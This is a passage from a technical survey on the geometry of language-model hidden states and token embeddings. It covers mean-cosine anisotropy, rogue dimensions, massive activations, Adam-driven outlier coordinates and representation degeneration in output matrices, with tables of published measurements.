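The choice of text can change the mean cosine more than the choice of model can. In the same layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Li and colleagues' dispersion figures correspond to a mean cosine of 0.94 to 0.96 on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and 0.27 to 0.29 on IFEval (instructions to follow). A typical vector is thus about 13 degrees from the shared direction on MMLU and 58 degrees on IFEval.

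The spread within each range comes from whether the model answered correctly. On MMLU, questions it got right had a mean cosine about 0.016 lower than those it got wrong. The gap between the two benchmarks is about 40 times that difference, probably because exam questions share a format and often end the same way, and Li and colleagues measured only the hidden state at the end of each prompt.

Wagh and Singh found a similar contrast when they averaged Mamba's token outputs over each sentence. The mean cosine was 0.9966 on 1,500 pairs from a sentence-similarity test, but 0.453 on ten sentences about unrelated topics. Many pairs in the similarity test are close in meaning, so its average doesn't describe random sentences.

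The measured cosine also depends on where in a layer the hidden state is read. A transformer layer has two steps, self-attention and a feed-forward network, and each adds its result to the hidden state. In Li and colleagues' figures for the last block of GPT-2 small, the mean cosine is 0.17 after the attention step and 0.76 after the feed-forward step. Taken at face value, this would mean that one feed-forward network creates most of the cone. But Ethayarajh found values of about 0.6 or more in the layers just below, which makes a drop to 0.17 after the attention step hard to explain. The two studies may have measured different quantities.

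Before comparing two models, a researcher should therefore run both on the same text and read the same token positions at the same point in the layer. In the table below, a "comparable" value is a mean cosine between hidden states of single tokens or words sampled from ordinary text. Even the comparable values come from different texts, so small differences between them mean little. The values from Li and colleagues are 1 minus the dispersion. None of these models dates from 2026, and the Pythia results are a reason not to assume that a newer model has the same cone.

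| Model | Layer and vectors | Statistic | Value | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Ethayarajh) | Layers 2–8, sampled words | Mean cosine | about 0.6 | yes |
| GPT-2 (Ethayarajh) | Last layer, sampled words | Mean cosine | close to 1 | yes |
| GPT-2 (Timkey and van Schijndel) | Last layer, sampled tokens | Mean cosine | 0.885 | yes |
| BERT (*Meaning at the Planck scale?*) | Words in physics texts | Mean cosine | slightly above 0.2 | roughly, specialised text |
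| GPT-2 small (Li and colleagues) | Last block, end of each segment | Mean cosine | 0.76 | roughly, one position only |
| GPT-2 large (Li and colleagues) | Last block, end of each segment | Mean cosine | 0.32 | roughly, one position only |
| GPT-2 small (Li and colleagues) | Last block, before the feed-forward step | Mean cosine | 0.17 | no, different readout point |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (Li and colleagues) | Last layer, exam questions | Mean cosine | 0.94–0.96 | no, shared prompt format |
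| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (Li and colleagues) | Last layer, instructions | Mean cosine | 0.27–0.29 | no, prompts only |
| RoBERTa (Wagh and Singh) | Average over each sentence | Mean cosine | 0.984 | no, averaged vectors and paired sentences |
| Mamba-130M (Wagh and Singh) | Average over each sentence | Mean cosine | 0.453 or 0.9966 | no, averaged vectors |
| Mamba-130M (Wagh and Singh) | Final recurrent state | Mean cosine | 0.9999 | no, recurrent state |
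| GPT-2 (Bihani and Rayz) | Highest value in any layer | Variance in ten leading directions | 97% | no, different statistic |

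## Checking whether a few coordinates produce the cone

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate, and you can't tell from a mean cosine whether the terms are of similar size. In several of the models above, one to three coordinates out of 768 account for nearly the whole sum. Timkey and van Schijndel named these coordinates rogue dimensions and gave a simple test for them. Very large values also cause a problem for recovering features that wouldn't show up in a table of angles between feature directions.

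### Splitting the cosine into coordinates

For two hidden states u and v, coordinate i contributes

u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

to the cosine. The test has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of tokens and average each coordinate's contribution over the pairs. The d averages add up to the mean cosine.
2. Rank the coordinates by average contribution, and divide each average by the mean cosine to get the coordinate's share.
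3. Delete the top few coordinates from every vector and recompute the cosines, including the lengths.
4. Correlate the new cosines with the old ones over the same pairs. The squared correlation, r², is the proportion of the variance in the old cosines that the new ones explain.

One pass through the data gives every coordinate's share, so the first step doesn't need pairs. Coordinate i's average contribution over all pairs is the square of the ith entry of m, the average unit vector.

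Timkey and van Schijndel ran the test on Wikipedia text with four transformers and two sets of static word vectors.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share of top coordinate | Share of top three | r² after deleting one | r² after deleting three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 (last) | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
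| RoBERTa, layer 12 (last) | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 (last) | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 8% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

With five coordinates deleted, the mean cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four transformers. (The published r² values for three and five deletions are identical in every transformer layer, though not for the word vectors, so one set is probably a copy of the other. The last column may really describe five deletions.)

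If a cone pointed in a random direction, the largest coordinate of that direction would typically account for about 1.4% of its squared length in 768 dimensions and about 3.1% in 300 dimensions. The top share for the 300-dimensional word2vec vectors is what chance would produce, while the transformers' shares are far above chance.

Timkey and van Schijndel go a little too far in concluding that anisotropy is an artefact of a few coordinates and not a global property of the space. Their test shows that the axis of the cone lies along a few coordinates, but not that the cone is unreal. The offset that all the vectors share is a single direction in any coordinate system. If we rotated the space so that XLNet's large coordinate was spread evenly over all 768, every cosine would stay the same, but deleting three coordinates would then barely change them.

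### Large means and large variances

A coordinate can dominate the cosines by having a large mean or a large variance, and the two have very different effects. Suppose hidden states have 768 coordinates, and the last 767 form a random unit vector. The cosine between two of these unit vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.036.

Suppose the first coordinate is 2 for every token and the other 767 form a random unit vector. Each full vector then has squared length 5, and the cosine between two of them is (4 + c)/5, where c is the cosine computed from the other 767 coordinates alone. The mean cosine is 0.8 and the standard deviation is only 0.007. The vectors lie in a narrow cone, but all the variation in their cosines comes from the other 767 coordinates. The r² between the cosines before and after deleting the first coordinate is therefore 1, and the most similar pairs remain the most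 similar.

Now suppose the first coordinate is 2 for half the tokens and −2 for the other half. The cosines cluster around 0.8 and −0.8, so their mean is about zero and shows no cone. The ranking in step 2 would also miss the coordinate, because its average contribution is zero. But the coordinate determines almost all the variation in the cosines, and deleting it lowers r² to about 0.0001, so it makes sense to rank the coordinates by variance as well.

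Real models have both large coordinates that are nearly constant and large coordinates that vary. In GPT-2's layer 11, the top coordinate contributes over a quarter of the mean cosine, but deleting it leaves r² at 0.967, so it acts mainly as a constant. Deleting more coordinates lowers r² to 0.352, so other large coordinates must vary a good deal. In BERT's layer 11, one coordinate accounts for most of both the mean cosine and the variation.

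XLNet's last layer is similar. Its largest coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were 180 for every token, the mean cosine similarity would be about 0.986. The measured mean is 0.884, so the coordinate must be far smaller, or negative, for some tokens. By contrast, *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) tracked individual coordinates during training and found that the large ones had shifted means rather than larger scales.

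The right correction depends on whether a coordinate has a large mean or a large variance. Subtracting the mean vector removes a constant, while standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which corrects large variances too. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the cosines between words with human ratings of word similarity on four datasets. Standardising improved the match in almost every layer of every model, apart from BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have exceptionally high variance. After standardising, cosines from the later layers matched the ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, so the apparent loss of word meaning in late layers was largely due to how similarity was measured.

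Parupudi (2026) extended the comparison to nineteen models, some with seven billion parameters, and nineteen similarity measures in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. In GPT-2, a single coordinate held 41% of the variance of the sentence vectors. The larger this share was, the more a measure based on the rank order of the coordinates outperformed cosine similarity. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, removing the ten leading directions raised cosine's average correlation with the correct answers from 0.324 to 0.417 and almost eliminated the advantage of the other measures. Removing ten random directions changed little. In the other ten models, removing the leading directions made cosine slightly worse, so those directions must carry useful information in these models.

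### What the model uses these coordinates for

A coordinate can dominate the cosines without dominating the predictions, because the weights applied to it can be small. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the rogue dimensions, the coordinates that dominate the cosine, changed the predictions very little. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary coordinates did, but not in proportion to their share of the cosine.

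*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger effect in BERT. The researchers zeroed the normalisation weights and constants of two coordinates in all twelve layers, 48 parameters out of 110 million. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random coordinates had no effect. The two results are compatible because the interventions differed. Puccetti and colleagues intervened in every layer and chose coordinates partly for the damage that removing them caused, while Timkey and van Schijndel intervened in one late layer and chose coordinates by their contribution to the cosine.

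The size of BERT's outlier coordinates correlates with how common the current token was in the training data. To check whether frequency was a cause, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. In the two trained with normal word frequencies, deleting the single most damaging coordinate lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9% and from 79.2% to 47.4%. For the third, they replaced many common tokens in the training text with rare ones, and the most damaging deletion lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. This is good evidence that frequency matters, though the replacements also damaged the text's grammar and meaning, and each condition had only one model.

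Frequent words can't be the only source of large coordinates, because speech models have them too. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found coordinates with very large means in wav2vec2 models and a mean cosine of 0.46. Puccetti and colleagues had reported no outliers in a model of the same family, but they counted a large coordinate as an outlier only if removing it harmed the model.

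Large coordinates can also carry information that a task depends on. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no tasks, then classified sentences with a threshold on the single coordinate with the highest variance. For GPT-2, this coordinate gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for the full model. For RoBERTa, it gave 71.2%, compared with 88.2%. Because Rudman and colleagues tested the models after fine-tuning, that training may have added the task information to a coordinate that was already large. Even so, deleting such a coordinate as noise could remove the feature a researcher is looking for.

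In larger and more recent models, the large last-layer coordinates often have a simpler role, which is to favor common tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and widths of 3,584 to 5,120. It counted a coordinate as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% for at least half of the inputs, and found between 4 and 38 per model. Zeroing the 36 outliers in Pythia-12B cut next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from about 7,500 to 11,100. With only those 36 coordinates left, the model predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the".

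The outliers raise the scores of common words regardless of context. When Pythia-12B correctly predicts "States", they still add about 5 to the score of "the", but the other coordinates outweigh them. Five of the eight models behave this way. Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of the Gemma 2 2B in the running example, does not. Zeroing its six outliers lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### Massive activations

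Rogue dimensions are large for most tokens, whereas massive activations are individual values that occur at only a few tokens and are thousands of times larger than the typical value. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports them in many model families. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median absolute value is 0.2. The model's massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates out of 4,096, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear after layer 2 and last until about layer 30 of 32. Neither coordinate is among the model's ten ordinary outlier coordinates.

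Massive activations produce very long vectors, which can distort IsoScore but barely affect a mean cosine. Sun and colleagues also showed that these values are effectively constants. The model stopped working when they set four of the values to zero, but perplexity on encyclopaedia text stayed at 5.47 when they set the same four to their averages. Zeroing a coordinate can therefore exaggerate its importance, because it removes a constant that later layers rely on. Replacing the coordinate with its mean is a better test of whether its variation matters.

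*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention step applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map pushes the token's hidden state towards one particular direction. An early feed-forward step then multiplies two nearly identical projections of the hidden state, which in effect squares its component along that direction, and writes a huge value into a few coordinates. The following layers only add to the hidden state, so the value persists until a late layer adds a similar value with the opposite sign. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary triggered this process when placed first.

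Researchers still disagree somewhat about what triggers massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they appear once a single coordinate of the input to that feed-forward step passes a threshold, and that an explanation from earlier in 2026 fits only a few models.

### Why training singles out coordinates

Rotating a transformer's hidden states together with its weights leaves its behaviour unchanged, so the architecture gives little reason to expect large values to line up with coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why they do in a 200-million-parameter model. They used kurtosis, which measures how extreme the largest values in a list are. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and therefore also for the coordinates of a random direction. The kurtosis of the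 model's hidden states was far above 3, but fell to 3 after a random rotation.

Elhage and colleagues ruled out two possible causes of the outliers. The first was layer normalisation's slight preference for coordinates, because the outliers remained under a version that treats all directions alike. The second was rounding error in computer arithmetic, because rotating the trained model barely changed its loss. The remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, so it depends on the choice of coordinates.

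Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam aligns the outliers with coordinates, at least in a small model. It doesn't show that gradient descent prevents a cone, because kurtosis can't detect a large offset spread over many coordinates.

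Normalisation also affects outliers, but not through how it treats individual coordinates. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found large outliers with every standard type of normalisation. They designed a block without the usual normalisation layers. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, this block reduced kurtosis by up to four orders of magnitude and matched the standard model's perplexity of 13.9. Optimisers that adapt to combinations of coordinates rather than to single coordinates also reduced the outliers.

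A large value can be useful to a model because normalisation divides the whole vector by its length, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models need some way to rescale their hidden states. When the researchers added a learned gate to the normalisation step of a 24-billion-parameter model, activations stayed small throughout training.

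Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached a similar result by training variants of a 7-billion-parameter model. In the standard version, the largest activation was 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. Also normalising the output of each block lowered the largest activation to 520 and the perplexity to 9.8. Removing weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, raised the largest activation to 12,275. Some kinds of gated attention also nearly eliminated massive activations without raising perplexity much. So models that develop massive activations during training rely on them, but models with other designs can work without them.

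*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) predicts that training with gradient descent, Muon or Shampoo does not single out particular coordinates, while training with Adam, Lion or Adafactor does. A model trained with one of the first three might have a narrow cone that no small set of coordinates explains, so it is safer to repeat the deletion test with the mean direction and the leading directions of variation, which don't depend on the coordinates.

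### Leakage from large coefficients

In the superposition formula, we can treat a massive activation as a feature j with a very large coefficient x_j. The embedding's dot product with another feature's direction w_i then includes the term x_j⟨w_i, w_j⟩, which can be large even when the cosine between w_i and w_j is small.

In the running example of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a typical cosine is 1/48, so a feature with coefficient 1 changes another feature's reading by about 0.02. Raising the coefficient to 50 increases this to about 1.04 without changing any angle in the dictionary. That is about as much as an ordinary active feature contributes to its own reading. With a threshold of 0.5, this one feature would cause about 5,200 false positives. The variance of the interference is the sum of the squared coefficients divided by the dimension d, so one feature at 50 adds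 as much variance as 2,500 features at 1.

LLaMA2-7B is more extreme. Its two massive values at the first token average about 2,557 and −1,507 and keep a nearly fixed ratio, so they act like one feature with a coefficient of about 3,000. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a typical cosine of 1/64 with that feature, which gives a projection of about 46. Judging from the median value of 0.2, the rest of the hidden state has a length of only about 20, so no ordinary feature could produce a projection that large.

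The coefficient varies by only about 5.5% from text to text, so subtracting its average at that token removes most of the leakage and leaves a typical leak of 2.6. Projecting the hidden state onto the space perpendicular to the large direction removes all the leakage, and removes only 1/4,096 of a random feature direction's squared length on average. Excluding these tokens also works and loses little, since they all point in almost the same direction.

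Orthogonal matching pursuit subtracts the strongest features first, so it handles large coefficients automatically, but only if the dictionary is exact. If the estimated direction of the LLaMA2-7B feature were off by one degree, the subtraction would leave an error of length 52, more than twice the length of the rest of the hidden state.

Rogue dimensions cause a milder form of the same problem at ordinary tokens. The decoder removes their constant part when it subtracts the offset b, but their variation remains. If one coordinate accounts for 41% of the variance, as in Parupudi's GPT-2 sentence vectors, it also accounts, on average, for 41% of the variance of a dot product with a random direction. Standardising the coordinates would reduce this share, but it would also change the angles between the feature directions and therefore their coherence.

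## Measuring token embedding and output matrices

If we treat tokens as features, the rows of a token matrix form a dictionary with one direction per token. We can then compare this dictionary directly with the limits on coherence and interference. Most of the literature, however, is about why the rows drift in a common direction during training.

### The skip-gram cone

Researchers found this kind of drift in word vectors before looking for it in transformers. Skip-gram with negative sampling, the method behind word2vec, learns a word vector and a context vector for each word. When two words occur near each other, training raises the dot product of the first word's word vector and the second's context vector. It also draws S random words and lowers the dot products of the first word's word vector with their context vectors.

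Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, trained 50-dimensional vectors on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 70,000 words. All the word vectors they sampled had a large positive dot product with the mean word vector, and the context vectors pointed the opposite way.

The likely cause is an imbalance early in training. Let σ be the model's estimated probability that a pair of words is real. An update pulls the word vector towards the observed context vector with weight 1 − σ and pushes it away from each of S random ones with weight σ. At the start σ is about 0.5 for every pair, so the total push is S times as strong as the pull. The two sets of vectors separate until most dot products are negative, which weakens the push. For "Tuesday", with S = 5, the weights settled at 0.693 for observed pairs and 0.138 for each random one, so the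 pull and the total push almost exactly balanced. Raising S from 1 to 15 strengthened the effect, and GloVe, which uses no negative samples, did not show it.

The cone had little effect on how well the vectors matched human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean vector changed the correlation with those ratings from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and from 0.556 to 0.575 on another. The cone also may not have been very narrow, since Mimno and Thompson report dot products rather than angles. The word2vec vectors that Timkey and van Schijndel measured had a mean cosine of 0.13 between pairs, which puts a typical vector about 69 degrees from the shared direction.

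### How training pushes rare tokens away

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, examined a translation transformer that used one matrix for both input and output. In a two-dimensional projection, its token vectors formed a narrow cone, and almost all the cosines between them were positive. They called this representation degeneration.

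Their explanation starts from the gradient of the loss. Let e_i be the output row of token i, h the final hidden state and p_i the probability that the model gives to token i. If t is the correct token, the loss is −log p_t, and a gradient step with learning rate η changes the rows by

Δe_t = η(1 − p_t)h

Δe_i = −ηp_i h for every other token i

The correct token's row moves towards the hidden state, and all other rows move away from it. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly all its updates push its row away from hidden states. Any two rare tokens get nearly the same updates, so their rows should end up close together.

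The extreme case is a token that never occurs in the training text. With all other parameters fixed, its row e affects the loss only through the average of log(exp(e · h_i) + C_i) over the hidden states h_i, where C_i is the contribution of the other tokens. Each term falls as e · h_i falls. Gao and colleagues call a direction v uniformly negative if it has a negative dot product with every hidden state. If such a direction exists, moving e further along it always lowers the loss, so no finite e is optimal and minimizing the loss drives the norm of e to infinity. The uniformly negative directions form a convex cone, and moving any unseen token's row along a direction in this cone lowers the loss.

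Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the hidden states, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

1. Suppose the hull contains the origin, so that Σ α_i h_i = 0 for some such weights. Taking the dot product with v gives Σ α_i (v · h_i) = 0. This is impossible if every v · h_i is negative.
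2. Suppose the hull does not contain the origin, and let q be its closest point to the origin. Every hidden state then satisfies q · h_i ≥ ‖q‖² > 0, so −q is a uniformly negative direction.

A cone of hidden states easily meets this condition. If they all lie within 90 degrees of some shared direction, they all have negative dot products with the opposite direction. Without a shared offset, the condition would fail on any realistic amount of text, because random directions almost always surround the origin once there are many more than 2d of them. *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2020) reports that two hidden states in its trained recurrent models almost never had a dot product of zero or less. If no pair does, the hull excludes the origin.

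Gao and colleagues also argue that layer normalisation practically guarantees the condition. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a vector's coordinates, rescales them, then multiplies each coordinate j by a learned g_j and adds a learned b_j. The coordinates sum to zero before the multiplication, so for every hidden state h, the sum of h_j/g_j equals the sum of b_j/g_j. All hidden states therefore lie on one flat surface, which misses the origin unless that sum is exactly zero. If the surface passes very close to the origin, though, the push is weak. The argument also doesn't cover models such as Llama, whose normalisation neither subtracts the mean nor adds a constant.

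For a token that is rare rather than absent, Gao and colleagues split the loss into a part from sentences without the token and a part from the small fraction ε of sentences that contain it. Let the first part have curvature of at least α, and let the second have curvature of at least −β and absolute value below B. If ε is below α/(α + β), the second part moves the best position for the row by a squared distance of at most

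4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

The first part is nearly the same for two rare tokens, so their best positions are close. The proof requires α to be positive, which weight decay can ensure. It applies only to rare tokens and doesn't explain why common tokens would lie near them.

### The cosine penalty

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues added γ times the average cosine between rows to the training loss, with γ = 1. By the identity for the mean cosine, this penalises the squared length of the average unit vector, so computing it takes only one pass through the vocabulary. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a small encyclopaedia corpus, fell from 65.8 to 64.1 for a recurrent model. English-to-German translation improved from 27.3 to 28.4 on BLEU, a 100-point score of overlap with human translations. The singular values of the translation model's token matrix also became more even.

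The language-modelling gain shrank when Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with every model on the same software version. The penalty lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 only from 64.30 to 64.13. Across eight comparisons, its largest gain on test data was 0.27, and two results got worse. Upgrading the software library alone improved one baseline by 1.24.

They also proved that the penalty can fail to prevent degeneration. For an unseen token, the penalty depends on the row's direction but not its length, so it doesn't stop the row from growing without bound. Because the token is only one of N in the vocabulary, changing its direction can lower the penalty by at most about 4γ/N. But leaving the cone of uniformly negative directions raises the loss, because the model then assigns the token some probability that should go to others. If that probability averages more than about 4γ/N, the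 best row lies inside the cone.

It is less clear how often this happens. With γ = 1, the condition requires a token to receive at least four times the average probability. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most a quarter of the vocabulary can meet it, and in a well-calibrated model those would be the more common tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that many low-frequency words meet the condition in their trained models, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

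Their own alternative pulls together the rows of tokens that occur in similar contexts. It beat the cosine penalty on test data in six of the eight comparisons, and improved on using no penalty by up to 0.83. A token matrix can evidently be improved without lowering every cosine, and lowering them all may not be the best method.

### Rare tokens and a common shift

To find out which tokens start the drift, in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) Yu, Song and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer and sorted its vocabulary into frequent, medium and rare tokens. The rare tokens, 20% of the vocabulary, separated from the rest first, and the others followed.

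To test whether the rare tokens caused this, they froze the rare rows at their starting values. The partition-function ratio, which is 1 when no direction stands out, rose from 0.293 to 0.739 over the whole matrix. Frozen rows stay short, which brings this ratio closer to 1 whatever their angles. But the ratio also rose from 0.426 to 0.840 for the frequent tokens, whose rows were free to move, so the rare tokens must have affected them. Overall perplexity stayed at 20.8, although the model became much worse at predicting the rare tokens.

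Yu and colleagues then divided a rare token's gradient into three parts: the pull towards hidden states where the token is correct, the push away from hidden states where a common token is correct, and the push away from hidden states where another rare token is correct. Blocking the push from common tokens' hidden states improved the ratio and cut perplexity on rare tokens almost tenfold. Blocking only the push from other rare tokens' hidden states had little effect.

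Their method, adaptive gradient gating, weakens these pushes according to how rarely a token has appeared in recent training batches. In a model with the GPT-2 medium architecture, the ratio rose from 0.377 to 0.813. Perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. The method scored 28.7 on the English-to-German translation test. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, had scored 28.45 on it with a different method, which makes the singular values of the output matrix decay slowly.

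*Too Much in Common* (Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, 2021) attributes the apparent narrow cone to a shift shared by the rows. At every training step, all rows except the correct token's receive a gradient in the same direction, so over many steps they drift together and acquire a common component. A cloud of points far from the origin looks like a cone from the origin, so raw cosines can't distinguish a shifted cloud from a degenerate matrix. Subtracting the mean row would leave a degenerate matrix concentrated in a few directions, but Biś and colleagues found that the rows were almost isotropic after this subtraction.

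### Adam's part in the shift

The common push can't be the whole explanation, because the gradients cancel across rows. In the updates above, the correct token's row moves by η(1 − p_t)h, and the other tokens' rows move by a total of −η(1 − p_t)h. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that plain gradient descent therefore leaves the mean row where it started, with or without momentum.

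Adam breaks this balance because it divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradient. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. So if one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, a gradient of the same size moves its row about 100 times as far. This amplifies the pushes on rare tokens much more than the pulls on common ones, so the mean row moves away from the hidden states.

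To test this, they modified Adam so that every row uses the squared gradients averaged over the whole vocabulary. They call this Coupled Adam. The table gives the length of the mean row divided by the average length of a row, and the loss on held-out text. All these models use the same matrix for input and output.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Mean-row ratio, Adam | Mean-row ratio, Coupled Adam | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam |
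|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 5 billion | 0.67 | 0.01 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.45 | 0.03 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.43 | 0.09 | 2.278 | 2.277 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

If all rows had the same length, the mean cosine would be the square of the ratio. With standard Adam, it would then be about 0.67 for the smallest model after 20 billion tokens and about 0.17 for the largest. The two largest sizes differ from the others in architecture and training data, so the table doesn't show that size alone weakens the shift.

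This is strong evidence that Adam causes most of the shift, at least in models of this kind. Removing nearly all of the shift had a much smaller effect on prediction. It lowered the smallest model's loss by 0.06, slightly raised the loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on less data, and made almost no difference to the two longest runs.

A mean row near zero doesn't rule out a cluster of rare tokens. In the earlier example of nine 1s and one −9, the mean was zero but the mean cosine was 0.64. Plain gradient descent could produce the same pattern if many rare rows moved slightly one way and a few common rows moved a long way in the opposite direction. This doesn't seem to have happened when Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained the smallest model's token matrix with gradient descent, since the partition-function ratio was at least 0.98.

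The derivation also covers only the output side. When the input and output embeddings share a matrix, each row also receives a gradient from its use as an input vector, and these input gradients need not cancel. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect this explains the shift that remains under Coupled Adam, but they did not test it. This explanation would fit the Pythia models, which have separate input and output matrices and are nearly isotropic.

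Even so, a shared matrix seems to behave mostly like an output matrix. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) cites a finding by Lopardo and colleagues (2026) that shared matrices are more similar to the output matrices of comparable models with separate matrices than to those models' input matrices.

### A shift that leaves predictions unchanged

The probability of token i is

p_i = exp(e_i · h) / Σ_j exp(e_j · h)

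If we add the same vector c to every output row, the softmax numerator and denominator are both multiplied by exp(c · h). This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every hidden state h. The logarithm of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is (e_i − e_j) · h, so only the differences between rows affect predictions.

Adding the same vector to every row does change the cosines. If the rows have unit length and are nearly perpendicular to one another, adding a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to all of them raises the cosine between every pair of rows to about 0.5, and adding one of length 3 raises it to about 0.9. The model would make the same predictions in all three cases, so the raw mean cosine of an output matrix is a poor measure of how well the model can distinguish tokens.

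This also rules out the explanation that the shift directly lowers the loss, since moving all rows together can't lower it. Moving the rare rows relative to the common ones can, because it makes rare tokens less probable in every context. If the hidden states share an offset, a difference between rare and common rows along that offset encodes token frequency. Subtracting the mean row correctly preserves this difference.

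The argument is exact only for a separate output matrix followed directly by a softmax. In a shared matrix, adding c would also change every token's starting vector, and therefore what the later layers compute. Gemma 2, the model in the running example, shares its matrix. It also applies a nonlinear function that limits the size of the scores before the softmax, so a common shift would not cancel exactly even on the output side.

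### Overlap and model width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated the rows of the output matrix as feature directions and measured their overlap in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, ranging from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they scaled the rows to unit length and averaged the squared cosines of all pairs. They did not subtract the mean row.

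The mean squared cosine fell roughly as 1/d across model widths, but Liu and colleagues describe the data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to measure the exponent. They use this trend to explain why wider models predict better. In their toy models, interference between features makes the loss fall as 1/d, and in the real models they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for the part of the loss that depends on width.

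Random directions give an overlap of 1/d, which is close to the minimum set by the Welch bound when rows far outnumber dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, with 256,128 rows, the difference is less than 1%. The trend therefore suggests that the rows spread over most of the available dimensions, but not that training arranged them better than chance would.

### How cones and small overlaps can coexist

A shared offset puts a floor under the mean squared cosine. If the mean cosine is a and the rows otherwise point in random directions, the mean squared cosine is about

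a² + (1 − a)²/d

The first term doesn't shrink with width. The total stays within a factor of two of 1/d only if a is at most about 1/√d, which is 0.02 for d = 2,304. If the smallest Coupled Adam baseline really has a mean cosine of 0.67, its mean squared cosine is at least 0.45, about 350 times 1/d at its width of 768. A matrix with a strong cone therefore can't also have overlaps close to 1/d.

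The cone that Gao and colleagues reported could have been weak. Their main evidence was a two-dimensional plot, which exaggerates a shared offset. Suppose the mean cosine is only 0.1 in their 512 dimensions. Each unit row then has a component of about 0.32 along the shared direction and about 0.04 along any other, so the plot would show a cone with a typical angle of about 8 degrees, although the true angle to the shared direction would be 72 degrees. About 99% of the cosines would be positive, as they observed, and one singular value would be more than seven times as large as the rest. The mean squared cosine would still be only six times 1/d.

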